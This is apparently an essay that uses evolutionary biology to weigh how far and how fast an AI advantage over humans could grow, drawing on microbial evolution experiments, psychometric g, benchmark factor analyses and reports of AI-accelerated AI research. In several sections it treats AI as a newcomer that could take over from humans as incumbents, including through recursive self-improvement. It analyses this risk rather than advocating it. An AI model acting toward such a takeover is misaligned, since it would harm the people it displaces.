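Biologists can test carry-over directly by letting microbes evolve in one environment and then measuring their fitness in others. Richard Lenski began the longest-running experiment of this kind in 1988, growing twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose. If the bacteria could adapt to glucose only by becoming less fit on other foods, they should soon have grown worse on those foods.

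*The Origins of Specialization*, a short review of the experiment, reports that over the first 2,000 generations the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. The best-studied clone (a strain grown from a single cell) showed 171 relative gains and 32 losses when its respiration was tested on many substances. It had five beneficial mutations, all of which seem to have been broadly useful. The likely reason is that a cell living on glucose alone has to build everything else it needs, so selection keeps the pathways that do this working, and other foods feed into some of the same pathways.

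Losses became more important later, and biologists have disagreed about the cause. One possibility is a trade-off, in which the mutation that helps on glucose does harm in other conditions. The other is that mutations damage functions the bacteria no longer use, and selection doesn't remove them. Biologists can test which explanation is right because some of the populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, and unused functions should decay most in those populations.

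*The problem of mediocre generalists* compares two studies of this question. After 20,000 generations, Cooper and Lenski found that the high-mutation populations had lost no more of their ability to use other foods than the other populations had, and that most losses had come early, while the bacteria were adapting fastest. Both findings suggested trade-offs. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested the populations again after 50,000 generations, using a different growth test and more nutrients. By then the high-mutation populations were clearly worse off, and Leiby and Marx concluded that the main cause was the accumulation of mutations in unused abilities. They also found some general improvements in the use of other foods.

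A trade-off limits how general an advantage can be, but loss through disuse does not, because a population that regularly encountered the other foods would have kept its ability to use them. Disuse can still leave a lineage dependent on specific features of its usual environment. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* reports that several of Lenski's populations came to need citrate, which helps them take up iron, to grow best on glucose.

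Yeast experiments cover more environments. Jerison, Nguyen Ba and colleagues evolved 20 populations in each of 11 environments for about 700 generations (*Chance and Necessity in the Pleiotropic Consequences of Adaptation for Budding Yeast*, 2020). They took one clone from each of the 213 populations not lost to pipetting errors and measured its fitness against the common ancestor in other conditions.

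Clones usually specialised, gaining fitness in the environment where they evolved and losing it in some of the others. In most environments, the average resident clone could outcompete most or all of the clones that had evolved elsewhere. The exception was a very acidic medium, where residents lost more than half of their contests.

How well a clone did in a new environment depended more on chance than on where it had evolved. Differences between home environments accounted for an average of 34% of the variation, and differences between clones from the same home environment accounted for 65%. Knowing a clone's most common mutations helped predict its performance, but about 40% of the variation remained unpredictable.

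The team also tested clones along scales of saltiness, temperature and acidity. Average fitness fell as conditions differed more from those the clones had evolved in, but many clones from one end of a scale had gained fitness at the other end. Almost every environment produced some generalists, which had improved along the whole scale. Only the clones from the more acidic media all did worse in the most alkaline conditions. If trade-offs were inevitable, clones with high fitness at one end should have had low fitness at the other, but Jerison and colleagues found no strong correlation of that kind.

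Some of the largest drops in fitness came mainly from a competitor's toxin rather than the physical environment. Many clones had lost a virus that gives yeast both a toxin and resistance to it. In three of the test conditions, these clones were 10 to 40% less fit than the ancestor, which still carried the virus and poisoned them. When Jerison and colleagues ran the cold-temperature competition against a strain without the virus, the clones were no longer at a disadvantage. Fitness depends on competitors as well as surroundings, so an advantage can disappear in familiar conditions when the competitor changes.

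Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, tracked 292 yeast mutants that had gained an advantage when glucose was scarce. Each mutant carried a DNA barcode. The researchers mixed the mutants with their ancestor and counted the barcodes over several rounds of growth to see which mutants became more common. They did this in 45 environments. Of these, 25 were the same as, or very close to, the conditions in which the mutants had gained their advantage, and 20 were substantially different.

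The ranking of the mutants largely held in the 25 similar environments but often did not hold in the others. Mutants with a disabled *IRA1* gene were the fittest in the environment where they evolved, but they did extremely badly in high salt and were at a strong disadvantage when the yeast went five days or more without fresh food. Mutants of another gene, *GPB2*, were not especially sensitive to salt, although both genes act on the same signalling pathway. Yeast with a doubled set of chromosomes had a similar advantage across all the environments.

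Kinsler and colleagues then asked how many separate traits were needed to explain the results. In the 25 similar environments, a single component, roughly a mutant's average fitness across them, accounted for 95% of the variation. They could detect seven more components, most of which explained very little of it. Yet some components that hardly mattered in these environments became important in more distant ones. A single measure of general fitness based on the 25 similar environments would therefore have predicted the yeast mutants' fitness in salt badly.

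Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations*, a 2023 study of yeast, found that most adapted lineages also had altered fitness in environments they had not evolved in, higher in some and lower in others. *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* (2026) found that a few components could describe the mutants' fitness around each of several very different environments, but that the set of components changed from one environment to another. Udekwu and Marx take a more hopeful view in their commentary on that study, *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (2026), that growth in new environments is fairly predictable.

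Fitness gains in these experiments therefore carried over to new conditions quite often, and more often when those conditions were similar to the original ones. They carried over more than the definition of fitness would suggest. However, all of the environments were laboratory cultures, so some of the gains that look general may be adaptations to laboratory life.

### Is any biological advantage general?

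The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has long argued that power is an advantage almost everywhere. In *The Evolution of Power* (2023), he uses the word in the physicist's sense of energy used per unit of time. An animal with more power can run faster, build a thicker shell or defend a larger territory. Powerful species also affect how others live. Weaker species often survive by evolving armour or by keeping to places with too little food to support strong enemies. In Vermeij's account, the most powerful organisms have tended to become more powerful over the history of life.

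Power, like intelligence, is useful for many things at once. But an obvious limit is that it requires a good supply of food, as does the bivalves' fast metabolism.

James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly take nearly the opposite position in their 2018 paper, *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy production rate*. They argue that almost all species are about equally fit because larger organisms produce less new tissue per gram of body per day but live longer. If one species is 16 times as heavy as another, the usual scaling rules predict that it produces tissue half as fast per gram but has generations twice as long, so both produce the same amount per gram per generation. A gram of dry tissue contains roughly 22.4 kilojoules in nearly any organism, and the share of production that goes into surviving offspring varies only moderately, from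 about 10 to 50%. Each species therefore passes on a similar amount of energy per gram to the next generation, and none has a built-in, lasting advantage.

The scaling relations are well supported, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Any species with steady numbers replaces itself exactly, whatever its circumstances, and species that failed to replace themselves have died out, so those that persist will look equally fit on this measure. Even the weaker species in the competition-colonisation model replaces itself exactly after losing four fifths of its range. Both views can therefore be right, because a powerful newcomer can take most of the space and food while its surviving neighbours are still "equally fit" in what is left. Vermeij's view is more relevant to an incumbent that cares about more than survival.

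### Do mental abilities go together?

If intelligence is general, someone who is good at one mental task should tend to be good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people and proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that one component explains 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores. Estimates of *g* from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* also predicts education, health and performance at work.

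Researchers still disagree about what general intelligence (*g*) is. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of test scores from *g* as a cause of them, such as the brain's speed or efficiency. Scores on different tests could also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, or because abilities help one another develop.

The percentage of variation explained is easy to misread because it depends partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With four uncorrelated tests this is 25%, so a first component that explains 25% of the variation in four tests is no evidence that they have anything in common.

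*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives about 40% as the share of variation in test scores that a general factor typically explains, and lists reports of such a factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds. A 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues, *The evolution of general intelligence*, found the evidence persuasive, especially for rodents and primates. But in 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, and the average was only 0.185. If four tests all correlate at that level, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.185)/4, or 39%, of the variation. So a factor that explains 40% of the variation in a small set of animal tests could easily reflect very weak links between abilities.

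Studies differ on whether a single general factor explains animals' performance across cognitive tests. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier animal studies with 15 correlations each, of which 6, 8 and 12 were below 0.25. Such studies often test fewer than 20 animals, so chance could hide a real link or create a false one. *A Modular Mind?* describes an earlier comparison of children and chimpanzees in which one factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) supports a general factor in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) treats such a factor as only a statistical construct until it has been validated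 against something outside the tests, such as how readily a dog explores.

All of these studies compare members of one species, while the second-species argument compares species. Weak correlations among chimpanzees are compatible with humans outperforming all chimpanzees at most mental tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. For example, if some pocket calculators are faster than others, the faster ones will score higher on addition, division and square roots. One factor will then explain nearly all the variation in their scores, even though none of them can do anything except arithmetic.

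### One factor in AI models

AI models have a stronger general factor than people do, at least on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard in which 96 combinations of model and setting had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation, close to the figure of about 81% that the formula above gives for twelve tests with that correlation. A related method, which counts only the variation that the benchmarks share, gave 74.5%.

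Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected about a quarter of the possible scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the remaining scores. The first is overall strength, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks, and the second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and online search. Their method uses a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its scores on the others, with a typical error of about four points out of 100. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

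These figures are high partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any list that mixes old and new models will show abilities rising together. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates the result. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 data points the true effect could be zero or twice as large. In Krakauer's smaller set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, in which adjusting for size on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remains after each of these adjustments.

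The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to support a trend, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor.

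A language model's ability can vary across tasks in ways its general score doesn't show. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated models' ability in separate academic subjects and found that most subjects rank models in nearly the same order as a general score, while a few rank them quite differently. *GENSTRAT* (2026) made a finer comparison, among strategy games. It predicted each model's strength at a game from its results on similar games, then measured the error. Some models consistently departed from the predictions more than others did. When the data for nine models were split randomly in half and the models were ranked by the size of their errors in each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.57. A model with a strong average can therefore be weak at a task even if it does well on similar ones.

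*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examined one such pattern in a network trained on an artificial task. To predict what came next, the network had to compute certain sums that it was not directly asked for. It learned to compute them for some inputs but not others, and those gaps partly explained its failures on the main task. Whether large commercial models fail for similar reasons is unknown, because nobody can list the intermediate steps their tasks require.

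### From test scores to the world

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two situations that could produce the same correlated scores. In the "deep" case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, they have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent case in the second component of the scores, which mostly picks out Anthropic's Claude models released by 2025. These were good at using software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on software use.

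For anyone affected by such a system, contingent generality could be as important as the deep kind, because a model trained on everything that matters in the economy is effective across the economy. In new conditions, however, a deeply general system keeps its advantage on tasks that nobody prepared it for, while a contingently general one needs new data and training for each extension, much as a lineage of yeast acquires salt tolerance only by evolving it. Contingent generality is therefore closer to a collection of fitness advantages than to the ability that Legg and Hutter set out to measure.

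The yeast results are a reason not to read too much into a dominant factor. One component explained 95% of the variation in the mutants' fitness across 25 similar environments, far more than *g* explains in people and about as much as the highest figures for AI models. Yet it failed to predict their fitness in some of the less similar environments. Benchmarks may resemble one another in the same way, since most have clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark, and they leave out much of what people do. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues mathematically that the number of clearly detectable factors in a set of benchmarks is a lower limit on the number of abilities that differ between models, because the benchmarks cannot reveal an ability that none of them draws on.

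Some evidence suggests that the shared factor extends beyond academic questions. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with software tools. These four didn't form a separate factor, and models' average scores on the remaining benchmarks explained about 77% of the variation in their scores on a work benchmark left out of the average. Using three factors raised this to 81%. But these benchmarks are still tests, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance in real jobs. By contrast, researchers studying human *g* have had a century to compare test scores with people's later lives.

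Epoch AI suggests a more direct check, which is to test models on something unusual that they could not have trained on and see whether the general factor predicts the results. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model. Kinsler and colleagues knew exactly which conditions their yeast had evolved in, so they could say how much each new environment differed from those conditions. Outside researchers mostly don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell whether a good score on a seemingly unusual task means that the model's ability carried over or that its training included similar tasks.

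## How fast an advantage grows and takes effect

An advantage can spread quickly through a population while staying the same size, or it can grow quickly, so that each generation has a larger lead over its rivals than the last. Plants with slightly lighter seeds may fill a valley in a few decades, but their seeds may take a million years to become much lighter.

### How a small advantage takes over

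Suppose a variant and its rival share a habitat with room for a fixed number of individuals, and the variant has a selection coefficient of *s*. The number of variants per rival then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. If *p*₀ is the variant's share of the population at the start and *p* is its share after *t* generations,

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1 + *s*)^*t* × *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)

The quantity *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

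ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *t* × ln(1 + *s*)

When *s* is small, ln(1 + *s*) is almost equal to *s*, so the log-odds rise by about *s* per generation. The share follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle.

A variant with a 0.1% share has log-odds of −6.9, and one with a 99.9% share has log-odds of +6.9. With an advantage of *s* = 0.01, the climb of 13.8 takes about 1,380 generations. That is 1,380 years for an annual plant, nearly 39,000 years for people at 28 years per generation, and just under a month for bacteria that divide every half hour. (These numbers, and the others in this calculation, are illustrations and not measurements of any species.)

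The equation leaves out luck, which matters most when the variant is rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new mutation with a small advantage has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early loss in a large population. At *s* = 0.01, about 98 out of 100 such advantageous mutations disappear.

Now let the advantage grow. If *s* starts at 0.01 and doubles every 100 generations, the total rise in log-odds after *t* generations is the area under the curve of *s*:

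0.01 × (100/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/100) − 1)

This reaches 13.8 after about 340 generations, a quarter of the time the fixed advantage takes. By then, the variant with the fixed advantage has a share of only 2.9%. The two start out identical, so measuring *s* only once, at the beginning, would not reveal which takeover was under way.

The same equation works for clades if the difference in net diversification replaces *s*. Net diversification is the rate at which a clade's species split minus the rate at which they die out. If two clades differ by 0.2 per million years, the clade with the higher rate takes about 46 million years to go from 1% to 99% of their combined species. Clades can replace one another a little faster. For example, multituberculates lasted for more than 20 million years after the first rodents appeared.

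But a clade's share of species can rise without harming other clades. Suppose a clade of one species grows at 0.2 per million years while another stays at 99 species. After about 46 million years, the growing clade has about 9,800 species, or 99% of the total, and the other still has 99. In a population of fixed size, a variant can gain only what its rival loses, but clades can grow into unused food and space, as the bivalves apparently did. The equation then describes how fast one clade's share grows, even though the other has lost nothing.

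### Improving by selection and by learning

Selection can improve a jaw only across generations, through differences in births and deaths. A rodent that fails to crack a seed doesn't grow a better jaw as a result. Some of its relatives may have slightly better jaws because of random mutations, and if those relatives raise more young, the average jaw in the next generation will be slightly better. An animal that learns can use feedback from each attempt. A squirrel that fails to open a nut from one side can try the other side the same afternoon.

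Biologists and physicists have tried to estimate how many bits of information a lineage can gain through natural selection. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a pair of animals has eight offspring and two survive to breed, selection provides at most log₂ 4, or two bits. It provides less if some of the deaths were accidents. A gene variant that spreads from 0.1% of a population to nearly all of it adds about ten bits. If that takes 1,380 generations, the average gain is 0.007 bits per generation, although selection can act on many genes at once.

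In a 1961 paper, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that adaptive evolution accumulates about 0.29 bits per generation, which adds up to roughly 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) put the upper limit at a few bits per generation for a whole organism and a small fraction of a bit for any one part of it. If Worden is right, the genetic instructions for a human brain differ from those for a chimpanzee's by no more than about five kilobytes.

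The physicist David MacKay's 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives a much higher figure for sexual species. In his model, a population that reproduces without sex gains about one bit per generation. Sex lets selection combine good genes from different parents, so the gain can reach roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, or 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. The model assumes strong selection and genes whose effects add up, so real populations probably gain much less. The rate remains uncertain, with estimates ranging from a third of a bit to thousands of bits, but they suggest that it is low compared with what an animal can take in through its senses.

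The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people add about two bits per second to long-term memory and hold about a billion bits by late in life. On that estimate, a person learns as much in a few seconds as Worden's limit allows a lineage to gain in a generation. However, this comparison overstates learning's advantage. Most of what people remember has no bearing on their survival, and much of it is lost when they die, while a useful gene can last for hundreds of millions of years. Learning also depends on a brain that selection had to produce first.

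Evolution is sometimes faster than learning in calendar time. Bacteria have evolved resistance to some antibiotics within a few years of doctors starting to use them, which is less time than chemists usually need to develop a replacement. A microbe with a short generation time and an enormous population can adapt faster by evolving than a large animal can by learning.

The way AI models improve partly resembles both processes. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of examples, much as an animal adjusts after each attempt. Developers can then copy the model, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. They also choose what to improve. Selection favours a larger brain only where the reproductive benefit outweighs the need for more food, and for most lineages at most times it apparently didn't. The slow growth of brains over hundreds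 of millions of years is therefore weak evidence about how fast ability can grow when people are trying to increase it.

A more basic difference is that intelligence might speed up its own improvement. A better jaw doesn't bring the next improvement in jaws sooner, except by making the species more numerous, which gives it more mutations. A system that is good at AI research could help build a better system, which could then do the research even faster. In the takeover equation, this would mean that *s* keeps growing. Evidence about whether this is happening has to come from AI laboratories rather than the fossil record.

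### Rivals that adapt

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival doesn't change, but in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that rivals rarely stay the same. He had found that, within a given group of organisms, a lineage's risk of extinction hardly seemed to depend on how long it had lasted. If species steadily became better suited to their surroundings, older lineages ought to have been safer. Van Valen suggested that every species keeps improving, but its competitors, predators and parasites do too, so none gets ahead for long. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Later work has questioned how constant the risk of extinction is, but the idea that rivals wear down one another's advantages doesn't depend on that risk being constant.

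Counter-adaptation makes *s* shrink in the takeover equation. Suppose *s* starts at 0.01, as before, but halves every 100 generations. The area under the curve then never exceeds 0.01 × 100/ln 2, or about 1.44, so a variant that starts with a 0.1% share levels off at about 0.4%. If *s* instead doubled every 100 generations, the variant would take over the population in 340 generations.

Rabbits in Australia show how quickly a rival can respond. In 1950 the authorities released the myxoma virus to control them, and at first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. After successive epidemics, researchers caught young wild rabbits from one area and exposed them to a standard strain of the virus. The death rate fell from around 90% to roughly 30% within about seven years. The virus also evolved, and milder strains became common, probably because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass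 the infection on. The rabbits could survive enormous losses while they adapted because they breed fast. A species whose females have one calf every few years may die out before it can adapt.

For the same reason, a newcomer that learns has a large advantage over an incumbent that can only evolve. Hunters can change their methods from one hunt to the next, while their prey needs generations to evolve a response. Humans facing AI would be an incumbent that also learns, so they could respond much faster than any prey species. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly the AI improves.

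### A fast killer without a brain

A rival without intelligence can also harm an incumbent very quickly, leaving it little time to respond. The amphibian disease chytridiomycosis is a clear example. Two species of microscopic fungus cause it, and *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is by far the more destructive. The fungus infects the skin, through which amphibians regulate their water and salts.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, combined Red List records, published studies and the judgement of amphibian experts. They concluded that the fungal disease had caused declines in at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described, over about half a century. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. For comparison, cats threaten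 about 430 species and rodents about 420.

Most of the evidence is retrospective, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and biologists didn't discover the fungus until 1998. Where nobody had diagnosed infections in dying animals, the team looked for declines that fitted the known pattern of the disease. Habitat loss, climate or other invaders also contributed to the declines of some species, but they are less plausible explanations for the sudden mass deaths that the fungus caused in undisturbed places.

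Counter-adaptation has helped amphibians only a little so far. Of the 292 surviving species whose population trends Scheele and colleagues knew, 60 showed early signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations. Some of these recoveries may reflect the evolution of resistance. A species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovery if other factors were average. Larger amphibians, which take longer to mature, declined more severely and recovered less often. The fungus has also stayed highly lethal, and it doesn't die out with its victims because it can persist in tolerant hosts and in the environment.

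The fungus spread rapidly without improving rapidly. It didn't need to become deadlier during the 20th century, because it reached hundreds of species that had little or no defence against it. Africa, Europe and North America have had few recorded amphibian declines even though the fungus is widespread there, and no one has reported any in Asia, where it probably originated. Long coevolution with the fungus may have protected some of those amphibians, though poor records or unsuitable conditions could also explain part of the pattern.

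However, people carried the fungus around the world. Without trade, it might have taken far longer to reach the Americas and Australia, or never reached them. Human intelligence therefore accounts for some of the speed, although nobody intended the result and the fungus needed no human help to kill at each site. The case still shows that speed does not imply intelligence, because an incumbent can lose almost everything within decades to something that cannot learn or plan. Sustained improvement against adapting rivals would be a better sign of intelligence, but even that isn't conclusive, since influenza viruses evolve around human immunity year after year.

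### Are extinctions usually slow?

A different argument for worrying less is that past disasters unfolded slowly. Empires have mostly declined over decades or centuries. Estimates of the length of the end-Permian mass extinction range from tens of thousands of years to 15 million years, and estimates for the end-Cretaceous extinction range from about 1,000 to 71,000 years. On this view, anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity within days or months needs strong evidence, because such disasters have taken much longer in the past. A slow decline would also give people time to notice and respond.

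The fossil record is weaker evidence for slow extinction than it appears. A mass extinction lasts until most species have disappeared, but each one may disappear quickly within that period. Humans are a single species, so the speed of each extinction matters more here than the length of the whole event. Fossils are also too sparse to reveal a decline that took ten years, so a rapid extinction can look slow or leave no trace of its speed. Where people have counted living animals, they have often found steep declines, as with whales after industrial whaling began and amphibians after the chytrid fungus arrived.

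The speed of a collapse also depends on its cause. An empire that fell to armies on foot could not fall faster than the armies could walk. Slow historical collapses are some evidence that large systems have reserves and can absorb shocks. But modern weapons and transport have removed many of the old limits on speed, so these collapses are weak evidence of how quickly a disaster could unfold now, or how fast a cause that did not exist then could act.

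Even a takeover that looks gradual may leave little time. In the example where *s* doubles every 100 generations, the incumbent's share falls from 99.9% to 90% over the first 209 generations, then from 90% to 10% over the next 78. The incumbent's losses to date would therefore have understated the danger for more than half of the contest. A slow decline may also be irreversible, as in the competition-colonisation model, where the weaker species can gradually die out once its rival's colonisation rate rises far enough.

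### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, popularised it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, which means it grew eightfold in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present a November 2026 update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and they warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

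*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even on its most aggressive settings.

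If the estimate is right, AI is already helping to improve AI at a substantial rate. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. He notes that the released models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

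By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Both findings come from its assessment of the risk that people lose control of AI.

In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases (summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that he did not say the process runs by itself.

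The two accounts may be partly compatible. AI can help at many stages of building a model without making the whole process much faster, because the other stages still take as long as before. If AI made half of the work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 55% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8-fold. The lab's circumstances may also have changed between the two statements. Still, "a major factor" and "no significant end-to-end acceleration" are hard to reconcile fully, and the October finding comes from a formal risk assessment, while the November remark came in an interview. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November doesn't settle the question, since a company can release several variants of one advance in quick succession.

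Direct tests show large gaps in AI's ability to do research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI reports better results on shorter work. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

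Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks badly overstate what AI does at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured. This is a serious objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of unsupervised research, but a weaker one to the claim that research is speeding up, because people can get a lot more done with an assistant that needs frequent help.

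The labs' own measures also show different trends. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's loss has recently improved faster than its earlier trend, but ECI and MCI, two indices that combine test results, show no such change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

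None of these measures converts into a selection coefficient. A model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't have twice the advantage over people, and a rate of progress that has doubled at one company won't necessarily double again. The evidence indicates that AI is improving rapidly and that, at Anthropic at least, AI itself is probably speeding up progress somewhat. It doesn't yet show how long the acceleration will last.

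People, unlike amphibians, can also try to slow the newcomer down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

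## What planning and goals add

A predator can use a stronger jaw only on prey it can reach and bite, but if it can plan, it can also work out how to reach the prey and change its plan when the prey responds.

### Planning step by step

Suppose a hunter on an unfamiliar island sees a small animal of a kind new to her run into a burrow too narrow for her arm. Her model of the situation is that the animal is in a tunnel and needs air, and that tunnels like this often have a second exit. She then simulates some actions. Digging would take all afternoon, but smoke from a fire at the entrance would soon fill the tunnel, and she predicts that the animal would run out of the other hole. So she chooses to find that hole, hang a net over it and only then light the fire. If nothing comes out, she revises her model. Perhaps there is a third hole, or the animal has plugged the tunnel behind it with earth.

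A burrow protects an animal from a fox even if the fox's bite becomes twice as strong, and foxes would need many generations to evolve narrower bodies. A stronger jaw may happen to crack a shell that its owner has never met before, but it is useless against problems that cracking can't solve. A human hunter has no trait that suits her to burrows, but she can work out how to smoke the animal out by combining what she has learned elsewhere about smoke, air and frightened animals.

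Planning reduces the number of attempts needed to succeed. If catching an animal takes five yes-or-no decisions and only one of the 32 combinations works, someone who tries them in random order needs 16.5 attempts on average. Someone whose model correctly rules out 28 of them needs 2.5. This reduction matters most when a failed attack can injure the attacker or teach the prey to stay away. But a bad model can be worse than none, because if it rules out the combination that works, all four remaining attempts fail.

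Simulation also takes work. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans, so a planner has to know which options to ignore.

Success often depends on predicting the rival's response. If the hunter had not done so, he or she would have lit the fire at once, and the animal would have escaped through the back. A rival that also plans is harder to predict. A person in the tunnel might guess that there was a net and wait for the fire to burn down. A planner using minimax, a cautious method from game theory, scores each option by the rival's most damaging reply and chooses the option with the best score.

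### Dennett's ladder

*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes four kinds of creature, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished by how they carry out trial and error. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives, by repeating actions that brought a reward. Popperian creatures test actions in their heads and discard the bad ones, so that, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, our theories can "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language, to benefit from what others have discovered. A hunter is Popperian when she imagines an animal's escape, and Gregorian because somebody taught her to make nets.

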